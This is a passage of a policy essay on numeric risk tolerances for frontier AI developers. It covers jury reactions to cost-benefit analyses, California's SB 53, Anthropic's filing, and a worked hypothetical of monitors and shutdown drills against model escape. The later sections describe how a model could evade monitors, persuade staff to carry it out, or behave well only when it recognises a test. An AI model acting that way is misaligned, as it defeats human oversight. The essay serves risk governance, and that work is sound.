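Developers avoid a literal zero because a company that accepted no chance of a catastrophe could not train a powerful model.

A numeric tolerance might also be embarrassing because the company's own leaders may think the risk is already above any limit they could defend. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 per cent, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Spread evenly over 20 years, even the lower figure is 50 times the highest yearly risk of death that HSE tolerates for a member of the public.

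Amodei's estimate covers all AI, however, and a company can argue that its own contribution to the risk is small or even negative. Suppose a company believes the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if it closes and 9 per cent if it stays open, because its safety research helps everyone. It would conclude that it makes the world safer, even though one of its own models might cause the catastrophe. Anthropic seems to reason in a similar way. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company presents its sale of shares to the public as a step towards mitigating the risks of AI.

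A company that sets a numeric tolerance would have to specify whether the number covers the chance that its models cause a catastrophe or the company's effect on the total risk. It could far exceed a limit on the first while staying well within a limit on the second.

Only circumstantial evidence suggests that developers avoid numeric limits because they would exceed them. The closest case is xAI, which put specific thresholds in its draft framework but left them out of the final one after Grok 4 had exceeded them. Those thresholds were for capability, and xAI may have had other reasons for leaving them out.

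### What competition explains

Developers say that competition affects what they will promise. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a fixed limit could "handicap development" if rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards. It quotes Google's framework, under which the company's adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. OpenAI may relax its safeguards in response to a less careful rival only if it confirms that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announces the change, and keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

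Whether one company's restraint reduces the overall risk depends on how its rivals respond. Suppose two developers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, for a combined risk of about 2 per cent. If one stops, the risk falls to 1 per cent, unless the other becomes more reckless or takes over its customers and expands. The remaining developer's risk would have to roughly double to cancel the benefit. That could happen, but a company that cites competition as a reason not to stop should explain why it expects an effect that large.

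Competition explains the lack of a stop rule much better than it explains the lack of a number. Anthropic does not promise to follow its recommendations for the whole industry alone, so it could include a maximum probability in them, but it has not done so.

### What juries have done with numbers

No AI developer has publicly cited fear of lawsuits as its reason for avoiding a number, but American carmakers' experience shows why a company's lawyers might advise against one.

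In 1972 a car hit a Ford Pinto from behind on a motorway. The Pinto caught fire, and the crash killed the driver and seriously injured a 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. At the trial, the victims' lawyers used a Ford analysis that put the cost of changes to prevent fuel fires at $137.5 million, or $11 a car, and the benefit at $49.6 million. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, meant to punish the company rather than compensate the victims, but this was later reduced to $3.5 million. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, points out that Ford had prepared the analysis in response to a possible safety regulation, and that it covered fires after rollovers, not rear collisions.

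Ford's analysis also undervalued deaths. It put each one at $200,000, based on what courts typically awarded to a victim's estate. An engineer at General Motors used the same value in a 1973 memo and concluded that preventing all fuel fires was worth about $2.20 per new car. The memo resurfaced at a trial over a 1979 Chevrolet, where the plaintiffs said that moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59 a car. In 1999 the jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages. "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them," one juror said. By Viscusi's calculation, a more realistic value of $7 million per death would have raised the $2.20 figure to $77, so a proper analysis would have supported moving the tank.

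These cases do not show whether jurors object to bad analyses or to any analysis that weighs lives against money. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tested this by giving 489 people eligible for jury service a case about a faulty electrical system in a car. The company could have prevented ten expected deaths for $40 million, or $4 million per life, but did not. Each group read a different account of how the company made that decision. Viscusi (2002), in *Punitive Damages*, reported a follow-up with 206 people. The first three rows of the table come from the first experiment and the other two from the follow-up.

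| What the company had done | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis that valued a life at $800,000, the amount courts had awarded | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis that valued a life at $3 million, as the regulator did | No lower | $10 million |
| An engineer's analysis that the company did not use | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an explanation of how similar ones had improved safety | 76% | $1 million |

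In the third row, the company followed the regulator's method. The change would have cost $4 million for each life saved, more than the regulator's value of $3 million, so by that standard the company was right to reject it. The median award against this company was still ten times the median award against the company that had done no analysis. Viscusi suspects that participants treated the company's value for a life as a starting point and chose a larger sum to send a message.

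In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun accepts that the awards rose but questions Viscusi's explanation. Viscusi partly blames hindsight bias, in which people who know about an accident overestimate how predictable it was. MacCoun doubts that this explains the differences between groups, because everyone in the experiment knew about the same accident. Participants may have thought it worse for a company to put a price on lives and then go ahead. MacCoun also cautions that simulated trials can show that a bias exists but cannot measure its size in real trials.

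Viscusi's funding is another reason for caution. According to Multinational Monitor (1999), Exxon was appealing $5 billion in punitive damages for an oil spill when it funded him to study the issue in 1998. His results may still be right, but they would be more convincing if researchers without such funding had repeated them.

### How far the car cases apply to AI

A plaintiff's lawyer could use a numeric tolerance much as they would use a price put on a life, even though the two are different. Suppose a developer had published a maximum acceptable probability of 1 in 1,000 a year for an attack on a water supply using its AI model, and criminals then carried out such an attack and killed 60 people. The lawyer would tell the jury that the company had decided in advance how often this was allowed to happen. The company might make matters worse by replying that it had stayed within its limit.

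No one could sue a company after human extinction, so a company could publish a tolerance for extinction risk alone with less legal risk than one covering disasters that people survive. Lawyers might still quote it in a lawsuit over a smaller disaster.

Silence does not offer much protection either. In Viscusi's first experiment, 85 per cent of participants wanted to punish the company that had done no analysis. Plaintiffs' lawyers can also quote what AI executives have already said about the danger.

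Avoiding analysis can also do harm. General Motors told its staff to avoid the word "defect", and its 315-page report on faulty ignition switches, published in 2014, mentioned no safety study of the switch. At the time, the company attributed 13 deaths to the fault. At the $9.1 million per death that the US transport department used, preventing those deaths was worth $118 million, more than the estimated $100 million cost of a recall. Viscusi suspects that the company had learned from earlier verdicts not to write such analyses, but acknowledges that nobody has established the connection.

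He proposes barring plaintiffs from introducing a company's analysis if it follows federal methods, uses the government's value for a life and shows that the rejected safety measure was not worth its cost. A similar protection for AI developers would need an official maximum risk that a court could compare with the company's number.

### What disclosure laws reward

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as milder than SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Like HSE's criterion for chemical sites, the definition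 starts at about 50 deaths, but it sets no minimum probability for a risk to count as "material".

California's frontier AI law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a company's compliance with its own framework (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). Large developers must also assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally and send summaries of those assessments to the state, normally every three months (Wilson Sonsini, *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers*, 2025).

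A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that the ban on misleading statements encourages companies to avoid talking about catastrophes. The law makes such silence less likely by exempting reasonable statements made in good faith. Legislators added that exemption as they narrowed the bill, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

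SB 53 may discourage developers from stating numbers because it penalizes companies that break their own frameworks, and the state can investigate a numerical promise more easily than a promise to keep risk "low". The fine would be small for a large company, but a finding that the company had broken its promise could help plaintiffs in a much larger lawsuit.

According to Anthropic, New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. A duty to publish a framework does not by itself set a maximum acceptable risk.

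Securities law, by contrast, encourages companies to describe dangers at length, because investors can sue over risks a company failed to disclose. When Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026, it warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Ortutay reports that risk factors took up 93 of the filing's 335 pages. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) reports that they ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

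Some of Anthropic's warnings bear directly on whether it could keep to a numeric limit. It said its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline". It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Anthropic is evidently willing to tell investors that its products might endanger humanity, so reluctance to mention extinction cannot explain why it has not set a tolerance for that risk. The warnings that Nolan quotes describe what could happen, not how much risk the company would accept. If it published a numeric tolerance with a stop rule, the company would also be telling investors when it might have to give up revenue.

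### Who should choose the number

Companies in other industries use numeric limits largely because regulators such as HSE and the FAA set them. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators are also the most legitimate source of a limit for AI, because choosing one means judging the value of a life, the interests of future generations and how cautious to be under uncertainty. The Frontier Model Forum says the final decision on acceptable risk needs public debate and "appropriate governance structures".

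A developer may argue that it has no standing to decide what chance of catastrophe is tolerable for everyone else. That is a strong reason not to settle the number alone, but a weak reason to leave it unstated. A developer accepts some chance of catastrophe whenever it releases a powerful model, and it has no better standing to impose that chance on others without saying what it is. It could publish a provisional limit and invite a regulator to replace it.

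Governments have already asked developers for something similar to a risk appetite statement. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They could define these thresholds by risk estimates or by model capabilities, and they usually chose capabilities.

A limit set by a regulator would remove several of the developers' objections. It would also apply to competitors under the regulator's jurisdiction, and a public body would be responsible for choosing it. It might also help developers in court. According to Viscusi, a Texas court overturned punitive damages against Ford over a seat-belt part because the part was consistent with what the federal safety regulator had found acceptable.

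Regulators could also contribute information that companies lack. Developers know what their models can do, but governments hold the intelligence about terrorist groups and weaknesses in national defences, and estimating how likely a group is to use a model in an attack requires both kinds of information.

Risk estimates would still be unreliable under a numeric limit, and companies would have more reason to produce low ones. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each stage of a biological attack, from the initial idea to the release of the weapon. An assessor who sees only one stage would find it harder to steer the total below the limit.

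Regulators have no especially good method for choosing the number, either. Most appear to have copied limits from other industries or countries. Koessler and colleagues report maximum frequencies ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year for accidents that kill 1,000 people. Shipping regulators were unusual in weighing deaths against benefits. They calculated airlines' revenue per death, using revenue as the measure of aviation's benefit, and applied the ratio to ships. For AI, revenue would leave out much of the value of scientific discoveries. An official limit could therefore be as arbitrary as a company's own, but it would also apply to competitors, and voters could press for a change.

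American developers have seen little sign that such a limit is coming. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that safety discussions had yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level.

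## The three forms applied to one extinction-level AI harm

No developer has adopted a limit on extinction-level harm in any of the three forms, so this section compares them using an invented developer, Alder, and invented figures. Alder trains one large model a year and rents out up to 100,000 running copies of it. Its board wants a statement about permanent loss of human control, meaning that nobody can ever again shut down or correct an AI system capable enough to decide what happens to everyone else.

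The board considers three drafts:

- Zero tolerance: "We accept no permanent loss of human control over any system we build."
- Numeric tolerance: "The chance that our systems cause a permanent loss of human control must stay below 1 in 100 million a year."
- Return-period appetite: "The loss from our systems escaping control that we expect to reach or exceed once in 250 years must stay below $2 billion."

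### Zero tolerance as a list of forbidden acts

Alder's engineers cannot obey the first draft as written, because no one knows in advance which model would escape. A lawyer makes a similar point about proposed bans on advanced AI in *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)*. The law has to act before the harm, and nuclear treaties succeeded by banning concrete precursors. Alder therefore rewrites its zero as four rules:

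- Nobody may release a model, or let staff use it internally, before the required evaluations are complete.
- Nobody may switch off the monitoring while a model is running.
- Nobody may give a model permission to copy itself or to start a training run.
- Nobody may run a copy that the emergency shutdown cannot reach.

Under the first rule, the release software rejects any model without a certificate from the head of evaluations. If a model is released without one, the head of release must withdraw it. The rule covers internal use because a model could escape before any customer uses it.

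The last two rules resemble examples from the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched at the United Nations in September 2025 and signed by more than 300 prominent figures. The campaign defines red lines as prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours that are too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. One would ban systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. Another would ban systems that people cannot immediately shut down if they lose meaningful control of them.

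These examples are harder to obey than Alder's rules. An engineer can refuse to give a model permission to copy itself but may not be able to stop it from finding another way, so for the developer, a ban on a model's behaviour is a limit on an outcome. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes self-replication as easier to define than "power-seeking" because it involves identifiable actions. But the article also states that developers of today's language models probably cannot prove that their systems will not cross a given line.

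Taken strictly, such a red line would stop Alder from building its model. The article accepts this and argues that developers who can't make a rigorous safety case should redesign their systems. It compares them with nuclear operators, who must show extraordinarily low failure probabilities before they start up a plant. Applying that standard to AI would again require a number, because someone has to decide how low the probability must be.

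Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* criticised the campaign for leaving governments to draw the actual lines, which is the hard part. The organisers say scientists and diplomats have to negotiate the definitions. That is reasonable for a campaign trying to unite many countries, but Alder could not program its release software to enforce an undefined line.

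The campaign asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026. On 24 November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, was still urging them to agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). National laws have gone further on uses of AI than on loss of control. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that about half of the prohibitions on particular uses were in binding law, and about half named a way to detect violations. Few jurisdictions prohibited anything in the most dangerous areas, and nearly three quarters of the provisions on loss of control came from the United Arab Emirates.

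Alder's own rules also have a gap, because the company could complete every required evaluation, ignore the results and release the model. To close it, the board needs to set a pass mark, which requires deciding how much risk to accept.

### A numeric tolerance and its paired thresholds

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method for deriving a pass mark from an accepted risk. A developer first states its tolerance, ideally as a probability and a severity. If the severity is hard to measure, the developer can describe a scenario in words and give it a maximum probability, as Alder's second draft does.

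The developer then sets paired thresholds, one for a key risk indicator, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks, and one for a key control indicator, which measures how well a safeguard works. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a model that scores 60 per cent on a hacking benchmark needs a specified level of security to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in damage below 1 per cent. If the developer can't reach the required level of control, it must pause development.

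To link the thresholds to the tolerance, Alder needs a model of how the harm would happen. Its experts agree on this chain of events for a single year:

| Step | Assumed chance |
|---|---|
| The model would try to escape if it saw an opening | 1 in 100 |
| It can find a way out of Alder's network | 1 in 10 |
| The monitors miss the attempt | To be set |
| Nobody manages to shut down the escaped copies | 1 in 10 |
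| The escape leads to a permanent loss of control | 1 in 10 |

Without monitors, the yearly risk would be 1 in 100,000. Reducing it to 1 in 100 million requires monitors that miss at most 1 attempt in 1,000.

For the second step, Alder's key risk indicator can be how often the model gets out of a replica of the network. Its key control indicator is the share of staged escapes that the monitors miss. If the model gets out in 1 per cent of tests, the monitors can miss at most 1 attempt in 100. If it gets out in 10 per cent, they can miss at most 1 in 1,000. If Alder's best monitors miss 1 in 100, it has to stop at the weaker model, which gets out in 1 per cent of tests. Campos and colleagues expect developers to face this choice often, because they have few safeguards against the most serious risks and can mainly adjust how capable their models are.

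The first step is the weakest because nobody has a good way to measure whether a model would try to escape. The table shows how the results change if that assumption is ten times higher or lower. The number of staged escapes is how many Alder would have to run, without a miss, to support the required rate at 95 per cent confidence.

| Chance that the model would try | Monitors may miss | Staged escapes needed | Yearly risk if monitors miss 1 in 1,000 |
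|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 10 million |

Experts could defend any of these rows in good faith. If each of the four assumptions were ten times too low, the yearly risk would be 1 in 10,000, or 10,000 times the tolerance.

The steps may also be linked. A model clever enough to leave the network is probably better than most at avoiding the monitors, so multiplying the chances of each step understates the risk. There are also other routes to the same harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes fault trees, which work backwards from a failure and combine the events that could cause it. If Alder drew one, it might include criminals stealing the model and then losing control of it. A yearly chance of 1 in 10 million for that route would be ten times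 the tolerance, however good the monitors were.

Campos and colleagues acknowledge that current methods cannot rigorously show that a control threshold keeps risk below the tolerance. The calculation is still worth doing, because it makes the disputed assumption visible. An outsider who thinks 1 in 100 is too optimistic can work out how much better the monitors would have to be.

### What a return-period appetite can cap

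The third draft hardly limits the risk of extinction. It requires only that losses of $2 billion or more have a combined yearly chance below 1 in 250, so Alder could comply even if its yearly chance of permanently losing control were 1 in 1,000. To match the second draft, the board would have to cap the loss expected once in 100 million years, which would amount to a numeric tolerance.

Alder also has no loss curve. *Dark Speculation* (2025) presents a simple insurance model in which the total loss over a period is

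L = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

where N is the number of events and each Z is the loss from one of them. Analysts can try to estimate both for AI-assisted cybercrime, as *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does. But permanent loss of control has never happened, and five years without it would be consistent with a rate as high as 0.6 a year. It could also happen only once, so no record of past losses will ever build up. *Dark Speculation* adds that nobody can anticipate every way in which advanced AI might cause harm.

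An exposure cap, like a reinsurer's limit on the total value of the buildings it covers, does not need a curve. Alder could cap three things:

- the computing power used in any training run
- the number of copies running at once, at 100,000
- access to critical systems, with no copy able to control a power grid, a payment network or Alder's own monitors.

Alder can enforce all three with ordinary software. The program that starts new copies blocks the 100,001st, and if the count exceeds 100,000 anyway, the head of operations has to shut some down.

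These caps protect less than an insurer's do. A reinsurer that covers half as many buildings loses about half as much in the same storm. If Alder runs half as many copies, it may halve the chance that one escapes, but that copy could make thousands more, so the harm would be just as large. Restricting access is more useful because it limits what an escaped copy can do at first, though the copy might gain access later by hacking or deceiving someone.

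Koessler and colleagues consider computing power a very imperfect proxy for risk. They would still use it as a first filter to pick out models for closer study, because developers can measure it easily and forecast it early. A fixed cap also weakens over time. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed to train a given model each year, then after three years Alder could train a model that would once have needed eight times its cap.

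*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, combines controls on AI chips with restrictions on research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explains that under such a treaty, companies could continue to offer existing models but could not do research to build more capable ones. It leaves open which research would be forbidden. Inspectors can count chips, but they would have to judge whether a project to make models cheaper to run also makes them more capable.

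### How the drafts score

The table applies the five tests of enforceability to the operational limits, since the first and third drafts fail most of them as written.

| Test | Forbidden acts | Numeric tolerance with paired thresholds | Exposure caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone see a breach before the harm? | Yes | Partly: missed test escapes are visible, but the yearly chance is not | Yes |
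| Must a named person stop or change something? | Yes, the head of release for the first rule | Yes, if someone has the duty to halt development | Yes, the head of operations |
| Can an outsider check? | Yes, from release and access records | Partly: an outsider can repeat the tests but not confirm the assumptions | Yes, from chip counts and access logs |
| Does a sanction follow? | Depends on the law | Depends on the law | Depends on the law |
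| Can Alder stay within the limit? | Yes | Nobody knows | Yes, at the cost of some business |

Each form could lead to dismissals inside Alder, but only a law such as California's SB 53 can add a penalty from outside.

The numeric tolerance does worst of the three forms, but it is the only one that specifies an acceptable level of risk. Campos and colleagues point out that without a numeric tolerance, that level is only implicit in the choice of safeguards.

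### Ten developers and one total

Suppose Alder has nine competitors and all ten companies meet the same tolerance, each with a 1 in 100 million yearly chance of causing a permanent loss of control. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is about 1 in 10 million. If a government thought its citizens should face a yearly risk of at most 1 in 100 million, the combined risk would be ten times that limit, even though every company had complied.

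Adding the ten risks gives an upper bound even if the companies' failures are linked, for instance because they all buy the same monitoring software. But the sum leaves out harm that arises only when systems from different companies interact, because no company would count that in its own estimate.

To keep the total at 1 in 100 million, a regulator could give each company a tenth of it. Alder's monitors could then miss at most 1 escape in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000. Campos and colleagues describe a similar "budget" within one company, which might allocate more of its permitted risk to coding than to other abilities. Between companies, the regulator could divide the total in several ways:

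| Method | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Simple to calculate | A company can split in two to get a second share, and each newcomer shrinks the others' shares |
| Shares by computing power | Inspectors can measure it, and splitting a company gains nothing | The largest companies may impose the most risk, and buying chips earns a larger share |
| Auction | The companies that value the allowance most pay for it | A company that underestimates its risk needs to buy less |
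| Approval of each model from a common total | The regulator knows how much is left | Companies rush to apply before it runs out |

An auction would be the worst choice here. Auctions can work for pollution permits because inspectors can measure emissions, but they cannot measure the probability of a catastrophe. Allocating shares by computing power looks the most practical, provided the regulator fixes the shares in advance and reserves some for newcomers.

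The choice of method matters less than who makes the estimates. Dividing the tolerance by ten has the same effect on Alder's monitors as raising one disputed assumption tenfold. If each company chose its own assumptions, the most optimistic company could cancel out the effect of its smaller share. The regulator would need to prescribe a common risk model, as the Dutch government does for chemical sites, and accept that any mistake in it would affect every company.

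A national regulator also can't control foreign companies. If three of the ten were abroad and each had a 1 in a million yearly chance of causing the harm, the total would be 300 times the limit even if the other seven closed. Guterres has called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight. Such a framework could in principle divide a worldwide total.

### Combining the forms

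A regulator could combine the three forms. It would publish the sector's maximum of 1 in 100 million and use it, with the common risk model, to work out how good each company's monitors have to be. Alder's four rules on forbidden acts would apply without exceptions. The company would also have measured limits on precursors, such as these:

- Monitors miss at most 1 staged escape in 10,000.
- Staff can shut down every copy within five minutes, and prove it in a weekly drill.
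- If a model makes a real attempt to get past the monitors, staff suspend it until the regulator agrees to a restart.

Staff would not use the number directly in daily decisions. Suppose the monitors fail for two hours one night while the model keeps running. If Alder had only a numeric tolerance, an analyst could reasonably calculate that two hours had barely changed the yearly risk. Under the combined system, the engineer on duty has to shut down every copy immediately, and the head of operations informs the regulator in the morning.

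Koessler and colleagues propose basing capability thresholds on a maximum risk. The combined system adds fixed bans and a regulator that can keep a model switched off. The maximum risk gives the regulator a reason to tighten the limits when evidence changes. If new research showed that models try to escape ten times as often as the common risk model assumes, the permitted miss rate would fall to 1 in 100,000.

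### If the precursors are the wrong ones

Companies might meet every measured limit while the danger grows. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study of 25 researchers, quotes one as saying that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk it is meant to prevent. A ban on "autonomous self-improvement" addresses the danger directly, but compliance is hard to measure. Companies can easily measure whether a model stays below a maximum test score, but that score may have little to do with the danger.

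Alder could exploit that gap without lying. Its staff could stage clumsy escapes that any monitor would catch, or adjust the monitors until they detected the staged escapes and little else. The list of precursors could also omit the route a model ends up taking. Alder's limits mostly cover computer networks, but a model might persuade an employee to carry a copy of it out of the building.

Outside testers can make the tests harder to game by designing the staged escapes and keeping them secret until the day of the test. To find missing routes, Campos and colleagues recommend open-ended testing, in which people look for dangers that are not on any list. They want developers to revise the risk model when such a danger is found. Under the combined system, a successful attempt to persuade an employee in such a test would lead to a new limit. Exposure caps also help, because a copy that someone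 carries out by hand still starts without access to a power grid.

Some of the researchers would drop fixed limits. Five clearly preferred transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research, and one argued that banning a capability too early could block useful progress. Reports can help reveal that a limit is out of date, so the regulator could review each limit every six months. But a report does not oblige anyone to stop. A former researcher at a leading AI company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A crude rule is an advantage when the monitors fail, because a manager with a deadline can't argue with it.

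Even with these measures, a model could recognise tests and behave well only during them. Secret tests make recognition harder, but nobody can be sure that they prevent it. The regulator could add a rule that an inconclusive test counts as a failure. Alder would then have to stop whenever the testers could not rule out that the model had recognised the test. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, as the article on the OECD's site does. The rule would sometimes stop harmless models. Because tests are already becoming less informative for the most capable models, it might stop Alder's next model before anyone had evidence that it was dangerous.
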